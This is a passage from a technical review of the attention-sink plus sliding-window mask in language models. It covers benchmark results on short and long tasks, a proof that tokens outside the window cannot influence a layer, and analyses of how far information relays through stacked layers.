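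*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) notes that nearly all earlier studies found that more context lowers perplexity, even between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity tracked results on long-document tasks across versions of Llama-2-7B that differed only in how researchers had extended their context. A variant called LongPPL, which counts only the tokens whose prediction depends on context, also tracks such results well across different models.

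The correlation doesn't apply to the sink-plus-window mask, because the mask reduces how much text a model can access, while the methods in that comparison aim to increase it. *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring stability, recall and usefulness separately, each as a function of how far back the relevant text is.

### Short benchmarks with 64 tokens in view

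In August 2026, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues applied the mask with only 64 visible tokens (4+60) to eleven models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. They did no training and used six standard multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, the models kept 99.0% of their normal score across the six, and 93.2% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. A selection of the results, in percent:

| Model | MMLU, full attention | MMLU, 4+60 | Average of six, full attention | Average of six, 4+60 |
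|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.9 | 39.8 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.4 | 60.6 | 72.5 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.9 | 73.2 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 84.6 | 81.8 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.9 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 75.2 |

The figures for QwQ-32B need checking before anyone uses them. With the mask, all six of its scores are identical to the unmodified model's, while each of the other ten models lost between 2.8 and 6.2 points on MMLU. The mask clearly does affect QwQ-32B, because the 4+60 setting cut its accuracy from 74.0% to 0.1% on a test that requires written solutions to school mathematics problems. Most likely, the multiple-choice run did not apply the mask, or someone copied the row. Without QwQ-32B, the averages are 98.9% and 92.5%, so the overall finding still holds.

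The mask barely affects most of these benchmarks because it hides nothing in a text of 64 tokens or fewer, and many of the questions are that short. On the five benchmarks other than MMLU, no model's score moved by more than 1.1 points. MMLU is the exception because each prompt starts with five worked examples, so much of it lies outside the window. Guessing among four options already yields 25%, so a percentage of the normal score understates the MMLU loss. Of the points above 25%, the ten reliable models kept about 87%, ranging from 71% for Llama-2-7B to 95% for Qwen2.5-72B.

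In a separate run on three newer models, MMLU accuracy fell from 74.9% to 70.8% for Qwen3-8B, from 57.4% to 54.8% for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and from 77.8% to 74.4% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. These results are at the better end of the range.

These results show that models tolerate the mask on short tasks. They are not evidence of length extrapolation, since full attention also handles the same prompts. On long documents, the same models perform much worse with the mask than with full attention.

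The paper mainly compares the pattern with models that other researchers had converted to linear attention, usually with further training. This comparison does not depend on the faulty row. On the other three Qwen2.5 models, 4+60 kept more MMLU accuracy than any converted version. The only MMLU comparison it lost was on Llama-2-7B, by 0.9 points.

### Newer models past their training length

Since 2025, developers have trained many models on much longer texts, so the failures seen in 2023 appear at longer lengths, if at all. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) reports a developer-stated native length of 32,768 tokens for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and a configured length of 262,144 for a coding model from the same family. *Jet-Long* measured the perplexity of unmodified Qwen3 base models with full attention on 100 books.

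| Model | 32K tokens | 64K | 96K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.49 | 12.60 | 17.99 | 71.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.45 | 10.40 | 21.44 | 104.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.25 | 9.18 | 19.21 | 79.37 |

These models predict as well at twice their native length as they do at their native length, whereas Llama-2 had a perplexity of 8,500 at twice its training length. They eventually fail at three to four times their native length, but less abruptly.

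Developers who reach the limit often stop there instead of adding a mask. *Davinci-Tool* leaves blanks in its results where Qwen3's tool-use sessions outgrew 40,960 tokens. *LiveMem* (2026) is a memory system built on a Qwen3 model configured for 262,144 tokens. It deletes old cache entries but keeps the original positions of the rest, and its tests end at 256,000 tokens because prediction quality past the trained positions is uncertain. StreamingLLM's renumbering of positions would remove that particular limit.

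In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the pattern on a recent model past its training length. They gave Qwen3-1.7B difficult questions and let it reason for up to 262,144 tokens, eight times its native length. Their mask keeps the whole prompt, not just four tokens, plus a window of recent reasoning. The table gives accuracy over 64 runs on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

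| Window | AIME accuracy | Average tokens | GPQA accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7% | 47,643 | 35.9% | 30,107 |
| 4,096 | 33.9% | 29,943 | 37.0% | 16,707 |
| 8,192 | 35.8% | 19,373 | 38.0% | 13,605 |
| 16,384 | 35.3% | 19,872 | 38.2% | 14,378 |
| Full attention | 34.2% | 19,158 | 37.6% | 11,403 |

With a window of 4,096 tokens, the model scores nearly as well as with full attention but writes about 50% more, perhaps because it has to work out again what has left the window. With 2,048 tokens, it writes two and a half times as much on AIME as with full attention and still scores lower. The average answer exceeds the model's native context length only in that second case, so the table again mostly measures how well the model tolerates the pattern.

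The short answers probably also explain a conflict with the 2023 results. Muennighoff and colleagues let positions run on, so the distance to the prompt keeps growing. LLaMA-7B failed at once with this setup when Han and colleagues tested the mask alone, but in Muennighoff and colleagues' AIME comparison, the same setup did about as well as renumbering. Most answers presumably ended before the distances grew long enough to cause trouble, since Qwen3 still predicts well at 64,000 tokens with full attention.

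Programming problems needed a much longer window. On LiveCodeBench, only a window of at least 16,384 tokens matched full attention. Muennighoff and colleagues found that in individual answers, the model would begin a function, then reason in code comments for up to thousands of tokens. By the time it returned to the code, the start of the function could already be outside the window.

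## What is lost when the pattern ignores the content of the input?

Once the start of a function has left the window, the model can no longer attend to it, even if the next line of code depends on it. The same is true of any text outside the pattern, because position alone determines which keys a query can attend to. In tests with a single hidden fact, accuracy falls towards the probability that the fact lies within the pattern. Performance can drop more on tasks that need several facts or a long written answer.

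### A hidden token cannot change a layer's output

The limit follows from the attention formula. The sum for the weights and the sum for the output both run only over the positions visible to token *i*, a set that Child and colleagues call *S*ᵢ. If two texts of equal length differ only at some position *h* outside *S*ᵢ, the first layer therefore computes the same output for token *i* in both.

1. The set *S*ᵢ is the same for both texts, because it depends only on *i*, *s* and *r*.
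2. The query is the same, because it comes from token *i*, which the texts share.
3. Every key and value in the sums is the same, because each comes from a single token in *S*ᵢ, and *h* is not in *S*ᵢ. The distances between tokens are also the same.
4. Every term in both sums is therefore equal, and so is the output. The small network that follows attention works on each token separately, so it cannot bring the difference back.

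The argument doesn't depend on the meaning of token *h*. Suppose its key would score 10 against the query and the other 4,095 tokens in the context would score 0. Full attention would give *h* 84% of the weight. A 4+508 mask that hides *h* gives each of the 512 visible tokens a weight of 1/512, and these weights would be the same if the hidden score were −10. Step 3 of the proof fails for full attention because its sums include *h*. Step 1 fails for content-based selection because a change at *h* can add *h* to the selected set.

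The result also limits accuracy. If the hidden token is one of ten equally likely digits, a one-layer model makes the same prediction for all ten texts and is right for at most one of them. Training cannot raise this limit, because the output's derivative with respect to the hidden token is zero, so the layer receives no signal that it should have attended there. In a deeper model, tokens in between may pass along part of the information.

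### Random context access

In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*, Leng and colleagues call the missing ability "random context access". A model has it if, at any step, it can attend to any subset of the earlier tokens "in a data-dependent and lossless manner". Full attention meets this definition. State space models don't, because they lose information when they compress the whole history into a summary of fixed size.

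The sink-plus-window pattern passes that part for the tokens it keeps, because the cache holds their exact keys and values. It fails on "any subset", since most subsets include hidden tokens, and on "data-dependent", since the text doesn't affect which tokens stay visible. Leng and colleagues list these as two separate faults, locality constraints and static access patterns. The 2019 Sparse Transformer has only the second fault, because its relays connect all positions, but by the same routes for every text.

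Leng and colleagues also write that fixed patterns cannot generalize to lengths far beyond training. This is right about context use but not about prediction quality, which stayed level over millions of tokens in the 2023 runs. They trained models of about 240 million parameters and fine-tuned them on BABILong, a benchmark that scatters the facts of short reasoning puzzles through long filler text. Their sliding-window model settled at about 30%, no better than guessing, while their content-selecting model stayed accurate up to 8 million tokens. The sliding-window model was fine-tuned on the same puzzles, so lack of training does not explain its failure.

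### The positions that matter change with the text

A fixed pattern loses little when an attention head always needs the same positions. In the 128-layer image model that Child and colleagues inspected, many early layers attended to nearby pixels, and layers 19 and 20 split attention between rows and columns. A fixed rule can imitate these layers, but not those typical of the second half of the network, where the active positions varied with the input. Child and colleagues judged these patterns by eye from pictures of the weights, and they studied images rather than text.

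Jiang and colleagues measured this effect for text in their work on MInference. When LLaMA-3-8B read a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the roughly 4,000 key positions with the most attention received 96.8% of the total. When they reused those positions on a different prompt of the same length, the share fell to 83.7%, so the missed attention rose from 3.2% to 16.3%. Much of the 83.7% probably went to sinks and other positions that attract attention in any text, so the figure likely overstates how well the reused positions capture the new prompt's content. Even a small share of missed attention can matter, because a fact needed to answer a question may receive very little of the total.

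They also found that a given head keeps much the same type of pattern across prompts and tasks, but the positions it attends to change. The fixed mask suits A-shape heads. Vertical-slash heads attend to a few particular tokens and to tokens at regular distances, and both depend on the text. Block-sparse heads attend to scattered clusters, whose positions vary the most.

Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters with an ablation on looking up one entry in a long list of key-value pairs. They kept each head's type but froze the positions in the vertical-slash and block-sparse heads.

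| Model | Full attention | Positions chosen from the text | Frozen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-262K | 14.4% | 12.8% | 0.2% |
| Yi-9B-200K | 28.8% | 27.6% | 1.0% |

Finding a single passkey was easier than finding one entry in a list of thousands of similar ones, where small errors matter much more. With frozen positions, LLaMA-3 found the passkey 92.4% of the time and Yi 60.9%, compared with nearly 100% for both when positions were chosen based on the text.

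### Finding one fact in a text

If a fact is equally likely to be anywhere in a text of *n* tokens, the chance that it is in view at the end is (*s* + *r*)/*n*. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the last 508 positions make up 12.4%, and the four sink positions raise this to 12.5%. A model that could use only visible facts, and never guessed correctly, would find the fact one time in eight.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues ran three versions of a needle test on Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the model's accuracy under a 4+508 mask with the chance that the needle is in view. With full attention, the model scored between 99.8% and 100% in every cell.

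| Text length | Chance in view | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 69.0% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 2,048 | 25% | 33.6% | 51.0% | 64.8% |
| 4,096 | 12.5% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% |

The scores fall with length, as the simple formula predicts, but they stay above its predictions. At 4,096 tokens, a 4+124 mask lets the model attend directly to 3% of the text, yet the model still found 9% to 17% of the needles. Relaying through the layers could explain the excess, and some correct guesses may contribute. Llama-3.1-8B handles this length almost perfectly without the mask, so the mask must be the cause of the large loss.

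### LM-Infinite's 81.2% on passkey retrieval

One published result seems to contradict this. Han and colleagues hid a passkey at a random place in long filler text and asked Llama-2-7B-chat for it. In texts up to four times the training length, the model found the passkey 81.2% of the time on average with LM-Infinite, 44.0% when the text was truncated to about its last 4,000 tokens, and 0% without either change.

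| Text length | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the last 4,000 tokens | 67% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| Truncation | 66.0% | 55.3% | 38.8% | 32.8% | 27.3% |
| LM-Infinite | 70.3% | 90.8% | 86.5% | 79.3% | 79.1% |

Truncation follows the formula closely, but LM-Infinite does not, because for this test Han and colleagues switched on its optional lookup of tokens from the middle. From about the fifth layer up, the lookup gave each head five such tokens, which the software treats as though they were 2,048 tokens away, half the training length. The lookup selects tokens by content, so the proof above no longer applies. It also needs the keys of the whole text, which a fixed-size cache would have deleted.

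Two ablations support this reading. When the extra lookup began at the fourth or fifth layer, accuracy on held-out passkey texts was 94%. When it began at the eighth layer or later, accuracy was 45% to 46%, about the same as with truncation. The window alone would probably score about the same, though Han and colleagues do not report that run. The second ablation varied the number of extra tokens per head. Accuracy was 69% with one token, 81% with three or five, and 73% with 200. Five tokens scored 81% here but 94% in the best runs of the first ablation, probably because the second ablation let every layer use the lookup, which also gave 81% in the first.

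The option also contributed to LM-Infinite's result on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers. On inputs of 6,000 tokens, the model scored 31.3 with LM-Infinite, compared with 30.1 with truncation and 1.2 unmodified. Han and colleagues report that attending to the extra tokens was necessary for good performance. So neither the passkey score nor the Qasper score is evidence that a fixed pattern can find distant information.

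### Questions about long documents

Many questions need more than one fact. If a task needs *k* independently placed facts, and each is in view with probability *p*, all of them are in view with probability *p*^*k*. With a 4+508 mask and 4,096 tokens, this probability is 12.5% for one fact and 1.6% for two. Tasks such as finding the most frequent words in a text need nearly all of the text.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested the 4+508 mask on four long-text benchmarks. RULER is a set of synthetic tasks, here needle tests, tracing chains of variable assignments, and finding common words. LongBench-v2 is a harder, multiple-choice successor to LongBench. The table gives scores with full attention and then with the mask, for inputs of up to 16,000 tokens.

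| Model | RULER | LongBench | LongBench-v2 | BABILong, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.6 → 22.7 | 36.5 → 17.2 | 31.8 → 29.0 | 61.0 → 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 99.9 → 26.7 | 37.9 → 17.4 | 36.9 → 32.6 | 71.6 → 52.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 98.2 → 23.6 | 36.0 → 17.5 | 33.2 → 34.4 | 15.1 → 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 → 24.5 | 29.0 → 18.7 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 9.2 → 7.0 |

RULER gives the clearest result, since every model scores nearly perfectly with full attention and loses about three quarters of its score with the mask. A larger model barely helps, since Qwen2.5-32B has more than four times as many parameters as the 7B model but scores only four points higher. With 4+60, the 7B model's RULER score was only 4.0.

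The small losses on LongBench-v2 are less reassuring than they look, because its questions have four options and Llama-3.1-8B scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing, even with full attention. If guessing yields about 30% on BABILong, as it did for Leng and colleagues, the mask removed more than half of Qwen2.5-7B's margin over guessing. QwQ-32B and Llama-3.1-8B scored far below 30% on BABILong even with full attention, perhaps because they did not answer in the expected form, so their results are little help in judging the mask.

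A separate BABILong test on Llama-3.1-8B used a 4+252 mask. It covers only the first five puzzle types, so its figures are not comparable with those in the table.

| Total length | Puzzle only | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 74% | 70% | 67% | 60% |
| 4+252 | 55% | 20% | 19% | 15% |

Adding filler up to 1,000 tokens removed most of the accuracy. On puzzles about a relation between two things, accuracy without filler was 82% both with and without the mask. At 4,000 tokens, it was 18% with the mask and 67% without.

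Keeping more text postpones the loss. Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline a fixed pattern that keeps about the first 1,000 and the most recent 4,000 tokens. They applied it only while the model read the prompt, and let the model attend to everything while it wrote its answer. The table gives RULER scores for two models built for very long text.

| Text length | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
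|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-262K, full attention | 97.2 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 72.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-262K, fixed pattern | 97.2 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 17.2 | 14.2 | 9.4 |
| GLM-4-9B-1M, full attention | 93.8 | 91.6 | 89.3 | 87.4 | 85.2 | 80.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-1M, fixed pattern | 93.8 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 51.4 | 45.9 | 39.1 |

At 4,000 tokens, the pattern excludes no text, and the scores match. At 8,000, LLaMA-3 loses more than half of its score even though it can still attend to about 60% of the text, which fits a benchmark where many tasks need several facts. Using full attention while generating the answer did not recover the loss, perhaps partly because the first word of the answer still comes from the last token of the prompt, which could attend to only part of the text.

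The loss barely shows up in perplexity. On books of 100,000 tokens, the pattern raised perplexity over full attention by about 0.95 for LLaMA-3 and about 0.45 for Yi. But RULER scores at 128,000 tokens fell from 72.2 to 9.4 for LLaMA-3 and from 62.9 to 12.8 for Yi.

### Long answers push the question out of view

The mask can do harm even when the prompt is short. Each token the model writes moves the window forward by one, so a window of *r* recent tokens no longer includes any of the question once the answer is *r* tokens long. With a 4+60 mask, the 60th token of a solution can attend to none of the problem except whatever the four sink tokens contain.

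Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five worked examples in the prompt, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with no examples. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model and test | Full attention | 4+60 | 4+124 | 4+252 | 4+508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
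| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75.1 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 29.6 | 52.8 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 74.0 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 45.9 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HumanEval | 64.0 | 12.8 | 28.7 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, HumanEval | 54.9 | 17.7 | 40.2 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| QwQ-32B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 15.9 | 32.3 | 40.9 | 42.1 |

With 4 sink tokens and a window of the 60 most recent tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved none of the mathematics problems, but its average score on multiple-choice benchmarks fell by less than one point. Multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities of short answers, so the question stays close to the tokens being scored. A window size chosen from those scores alone could therefore be too small for the model to complete a calculation.

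With the 4+508 mask, the two 32-billion-parameter models match full attention on HumanEval, but the 7-billion-parameter model stays more than 24 points behind, and doubling its window from 256 to 512 tokens did not help. On GSM8K, all three still fall well short of full attention, although Llama-3.1-8B had almost fully recovered with the same mask. The cause of these differences is unclear, but solution length may play a part, since more of a longer solution is written after the problem has left the window.

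### Tasks that survive

The pattern works well when the needed text is recent. Xiao and colleagues recommend it for everyday conversation and questions about short documents, but advise against it for question answering or summarization on long ones. Their StreamEval test varies the distance to the answer and shows exactly where the pattern stops working. The table gives accuracy for Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct with four cache sizes, based on 10,000 questions per cell.

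| Distance to the answer, in tokens | 4+2044 | 4+4092 | 4+8188 | 4+16380 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.8% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| 1,840 | 75.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 73.8% |
| 2,300 | 0% | 61.6% | 50.1% | 40.5% |
| 4,600 | 0% | 0% | 62.8% | 46.9% |
| 9,200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.7% |
| 13,800 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28.5% |
| 18,400 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the answer has left the cache, the model answers no questions correctly. Information relayed through the layers does not help here, although it did in the needle tests, perhaps because a stream of similar lines is much harder to relay than one odd sentence. Accuracy also falls with distance inside the cache. With 16,384 visible tokens, the model correctly answers 77.7% of questions about text 460 tokens back but only 28.5% at 13,800, so the window size is only an upper limit on useful memory, which can be much smaller.

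The fixed pattern did not lower summary scores either, probably because the scores reward plausible wording more than coverage. In Jiang and colleagues' test on novels and other texts averaging 214,000 tokens, LLaMA-3-8B scored 20.2 with full attention and 21.0 with the fixed pattern. A model that saw about 5,000 tokens at a time can hardly have summarized a novel as well as one that had read all of it.

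Jiang and colleagues also suggest that local attention suits questions about dialogue, where LLaMA-3's score rose from 6.0 to 10.0 with the pattern. But the score of GLM-4, a much better model at that task, fell from 39.5 to 12.5. The benefit seems limited to models that could not already do the task.

### When early instructions leave the window

Chatbot conversations usually begin with a system prompt, a block of instructions that should apply throughout. With four sink tokens, nearly all of the prompt eventually leaves the window. In a cache of 4 sink tokens and 1,020 recent tokens, an instruction at token 200 is last visible to token 1,219. None of these experiments tests whether a model still follows such instructions once they have left the window.

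The closest evidence is Xiao and colleagues' LongBench comparison, where keeping only the first four tokens instead of the first 1,750 lowered the scores. Those 1,750 tokens include both the instructions and the opening of the document, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered. The RULER results with 1,000 initial tokens suggest a separate loss, because that mask kept the start of the prompt but hid the facts in the middle.

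Losing worked examples may do less harm than losing instructions. Llama-3.1-8B solved nearly as many GSM8K problems with 4+508 as with full attention, although most of its five examples had probably left the window by the end of a solution. The remaining text still shows the format of an answer. By the same reasoning, a model told to reply in French would probably keep doing so after the instruction left the window, because its recent replies are in French and it tends to continue them. A rule that applies only occasionally, such as never disclosing a customer's address, has no such examples in the conversation. If the customer asks for the address at token 5,000, the model has neither the rule nor an example of it in its window, and its answer will be as fluent as before.

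## Can stacked layers carry distant information into the window?

An instruction that has left the window can still influence an answer if tokens in between have passed it on from layer to layer. Trained models relay some information this way, but usually over a few windows at most, far less than their number of layers would allow.

### Nominal reach and measured reach

With a window of *r* recent tokens, including the current one, each layer can carry information *r* − 1 tokens further, so *L* layers reach back *L*(*r* − 1) tokens. This nominal reach is essentially what Chi and colleagues call the theoretical receptive field. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so its nominal reach with a 4+508 mask is 32 × 507 = 16,224 tokens.

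Suppose a 4,096-token text has a fact at token 100 and a question about it at the end. Token 607 can pick up the fact in one layer, token 1,114 can get it from token 607 in the next, and the last token can receive it in the eighth. A 32-layer model has more than enough layers for this. Yet Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B with this mask retrieved only 19% to 23% of the needles in texts of this length, compared with practically all of them with full attention.

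Those scores imply a rough effective reach. If the model found every needle up to some distance from the end of the text and none beyond it, that distance would be 780 to 940 tokens, less than two windows. The scores on texts of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens imply a similar cutoff, between about 690 and 1,330 tokens. A 4+124 mask has only a quarter of the nominal reach, but its implied cutoff on 4,096-token texts is still 380 to 700 tokens. Nominal reach is therefore a poor predictor of what a model can retrieve.

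Carrying the fact forward is difficult partly because a causal model computes the vectors of tokens 607 and 1,114 before it reads the question, when nothing yet marks the fact as worth keeping. With full attention, the model computes the query from the question and can attend directly to the fact.

### Dilution and the residual connection

In the 2025 MIT HAN Lab essay *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, Guangxuan Xiao, first author of the StreamingLLM paper, argues mathematically that effective reach is proportional to the window size *W*, regardless of the number of layers. *what i've been reading* (2025), a blog post reviewing the essay, presents the argument in two steps.

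The first step assumes that each token gives equal weight to all *W* tokens in its window and ignores the residual connection, which carries a token's own vector forward to the next layer. The influence of a token *d* positions back, after ℓ layers, is then

```
P_ℓ(d) = (1/W) · Σ_j P_(ℓ−1)(d − j)        j = 0 ... W − 1
```

Each layer moves the influence by a random distance between 0 and *W* − 1. The sum of these distances over *L* layers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29*W*√*L*. The review takes twice that, 0.58*W*√*L*, as the effective range, which is about 1,660 tokens for 32 layers and a window of 508.

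That figure describes only the width of the curve. The average hop is (*W* − 1)/2 tokens, so the curve's center is 32 × 253.5 = 8,112 tokens back. In this simplified model, the last token would draw nearly everything from a band between about 6,500 and 9,800 tokens back, and almost nothing from the latest words. Averaging alone therefore lets information travel far but blurs it, because no single token in that band contributes more than about 0.05% of the result.

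Real models do attend to the latest words, and the residual connection is the main reason. The second step of the argument adds it as a weighted average:

```
h_ℓ = α · h_(ℓ−1) + (1 − α) · (window average of h_(ℓ−1))
```

Here α is the share that a token keeps of its own vector, and the review puts it between 0.9 and 0.99. Information from *d* tokens back needs at least *d*/*W* hops, and each hop multiplies it by 1 − α, so the essay bounds the influence by *C*(1 − α)^(*d*/*W*), where *C* is a constant. *Stacking SWA Notes*, another short commentary, works this out for α = 0.95. The factor is 5% after one window, 0.25% after two and 0.0125% after three. Setting the limit at 1% gives

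```
range = 4.6 · W / (−ln(1 − α))
```

This is about 1.5 windows for α = 0.95 and 2 windows for α = 0.9. The formula does not include the number of layers, so according to the essay, depth does not help.

That conclusion is too strong even for the simplified model, because information that needs two hops can make them in any of 496 pairs of the 32 layers. Summing over all routes for α = 0.95 gives an average of 1.6 hops, and 99% of the influence comes from slightly less than the last three windows. With 64 layers, the 99% limit is more than four windows back. Depth therefore extends the reach, unless α rises as models get deeper. Still, three windows is a small fraction of the nominal 32, and it is close to the reach inferred from the needle scores for the 4+508 mask.

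Equal weighting is the weakest assumption. A head can put nearly all its weight on one token, so averaging dilutes that token's information very little. A later layer can also amplify a small component of a vector, so a contribution of 5% may still be readable.

*PowerAttention* (2025) proposes a different fixed pattern, whose reach doubles with every layer, to 2^*d* tokens after *d* layers. Links at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on achieve this because any distance below 2^*d* is a sum of at most *d* such hops. Seventeen layers would cover 131,072 tokens. The pattern scored 5% to 40% higher than other fixed patterns while using about as much computation as a sliding window, with the clearest gains on passkey retrieval and RULER. Recurrent layers can also carry information forward, and according to *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, they learn to do so better when combined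 with short attention windows.

### Where influence ends up as layers are added

The averaging model without residual connections is a special case of the analysis by Wu and colleagues in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They treat a mask as a graph, with an arrow from token *j* to token *i* if *i* can attend to *j*. A path of *t* arrows is a route that information can take through *t* layers. They define a center node as a token with a path to every other token. Multiplying the attention matrices of all layers gives the share of each final vector that comes from each input token.

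Influence on the last token can be traced backward as a random walk. The walk starts at the last token and, at each layer, either stays or moves to an earlier token, with probabilities equal to the attention weights. Once it reaches the first token, it stays there. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so before then there is always some chance of moving closer to the start. With enough layers, every walk ends at the first token, regardless of the text's content.

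Wu and colleagues prove that under a causal mask, token *j*'s share of the influence after *t* layers shrinks at least as fast as (1 − (*j* − 1)ε)^*t* for a small constant ε. A sliding window of *w* tokens slows this decay but doesn't stop it. The exponent in their bound is divided by 2⌈(*N* − 1)/(*w* − 1)⌉, where *N* is the length of the text. For 4,096 tokens and a window of 508, that divisor is 18, and ε also becomes much smaller. With a visible prefix, each prefix token keeps a share of the influence.

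They analyze windows and prefixes separately, but the backward walk also applies to a mask that combines them. At each layer, the walk jumps to a sink with a probability equal to the sink's weight, and it can never return to ordinary text. If the sinks took half the weight in every layer, only one walk in 256 would still be in ordinary text after eight steps, so the eight-step relay from token 100 would lose more than 99% of its influence to the sinks, before any loss from averaging. Real models lose less because they have residual connections and can use heads that give the sink little weight.

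Position encoding adds a competing effect. With ALiBi's distance penalty and an ordinary causal mask, Wu and colleagues find that the influence of a token at distance *x* after *t* layers is proportional to

```
binomial(t + x, x) · e^(−x·m)
```

The first factor counts the ways to divide the distance among the layers, and the second is the penalty for slope *m*. Within a single layer, the weight falls steadily with distance, but over many layers the influence peaks at a distance of about *t*/(*e*^*m* − 1). At 32 layers, the peak is about 8,200 tokens back for a slope of 1/256 and 49 tokens back for a slope of 1/2. Adding layers moves the peak farther back, as it moved the center of the bell curve in the averaging model.

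To test the direction of this effect, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the matching item among eight, with the answer at a random position. They then compared the networks' accuracy when the same item was the right answer at an earlier or a later position. The deeper the network, the more it favored the earlier position, with every position encoding they tried. These experiments and the theorems for windows and prefixes support the general tendency, but neither gives an effective reach for a 32-layer language model. Results on eight items are weak evidence about distances of thousands of tokens, and the theorems describe what happens as depth grows without limit.

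### Global tokens can relay, but sinks cannot

Encoders such as Longformer, which read a whole text at once, have a much shorter route between distant tokens. A global token gathers information from the whole text in one layer, and all tokens can read the result in the next. Any two tokens are therefore at most two steps apart, whatever the length of the text, but the information passed between them must fit into the vectors of a few global tokens.

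Beltagy and colleagues measured the value of global tokens on WikiHop, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Longformer read up to 4,096 tokens with a window of 512 and treated the question and the candidate answers as global tokens.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Longformer | 73.8% |
| Without separate matrices for global attention | 72.2% |
| Without global attention as well | 65.5% |
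| RoBERTa, reading the text in 512-token segments | 72.4% |

Removing global attention lowered the score by 6.7 points, even though the 12 stacked layers could still carry information roughly 3,000 tokens in either direction. More surprisingly, the last row shows that RoBERTa beat the windows-only Longformer by almost seven points without ever seeing two distant passages together. Each RoBERTa segment began with a copy of the question, so every passage could attend to it directly. In the windows-only Longformer, the question's information had to pass through several layers to reach most passages. These are single comparisons after short fine-tuning, but a difference this large probably reflects how hard it is to relay information through layers, even for a model trained to do it.

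Sink tokens cannot relay information from later text, because the causal mask hides that text from them. The first token attends only to itself in every layer, and the fourth attends only to the first four. Their keys and values are therefore the same whatever text follows. Sinks shorten the route only for information in the sink tokens themselves. A fact at token 2 is one step from the end of the text, but a fact at token 100 is still eight steps away.

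In a causal model, a useful relay has to come after the content it passes on, like the relay positions at the end of each block in the 2019 Sparse Transformer. Beltagy and colleagues also trained a causal version of Longformer, without global tokens, to predict text character by character. Its windows grew from 32 positions in the lowest layer to 512 in the highest, and two heads in the upper layers skipped positions so that their windows covered more text. In an early comparison on small models, growing windows scored 1.21 bits per character (lower is better), fixed windows 1.23 and shrinking windows 1.24. Skipping positions improved the best score to 1.20. The differences are small, as expected when most characters depend on nearby text.

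### Big Bird's theorems and their assumptions

The same distinction determines which theorems about sparse attention apply to the sink-plus-window pattern. Zaheer and colleagues prove that transformers with sparse attention are universal approximators. For any continuous function from *n* vectors with entries between 0 and 1 to *n* vectors, and any tolerance, some such transformer comes within that tolerance on average. The pattern only has to contain a star, meaning one extra token that attends to all others and that all others attend to. The proof doesn't need windows or random connections.

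In the proof, the network encodes the whole text in a single number held by the central token. Token 1 combines its content with this number, and the central token stores the result. Token 2 then does the same with the updated number, and so on. After *n* rounds, each possible input gives a different number, which further layers translate into the right output.

This shows what is possible in principle but reveals very little about practical models. The text length *n* is fixed in advance. The numbers grow enormously, and the translation step takes on the order of *n*/δ^(*nd*) layers, where *d* is the number of entries per vector and δ is the grid spacing used to round the inputs in the proof. For ten tokens with one entry each and a spacing of 0.1, that is about a hundred billion layers. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training would produce such a network.

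It does not cover sink tokens, because a sink cannot attend to the rest of the text and so a sink-plus-window mask contains no star. A fixed-depth model with this mask therefore cannot respond to tokens beyond its nominal reach.

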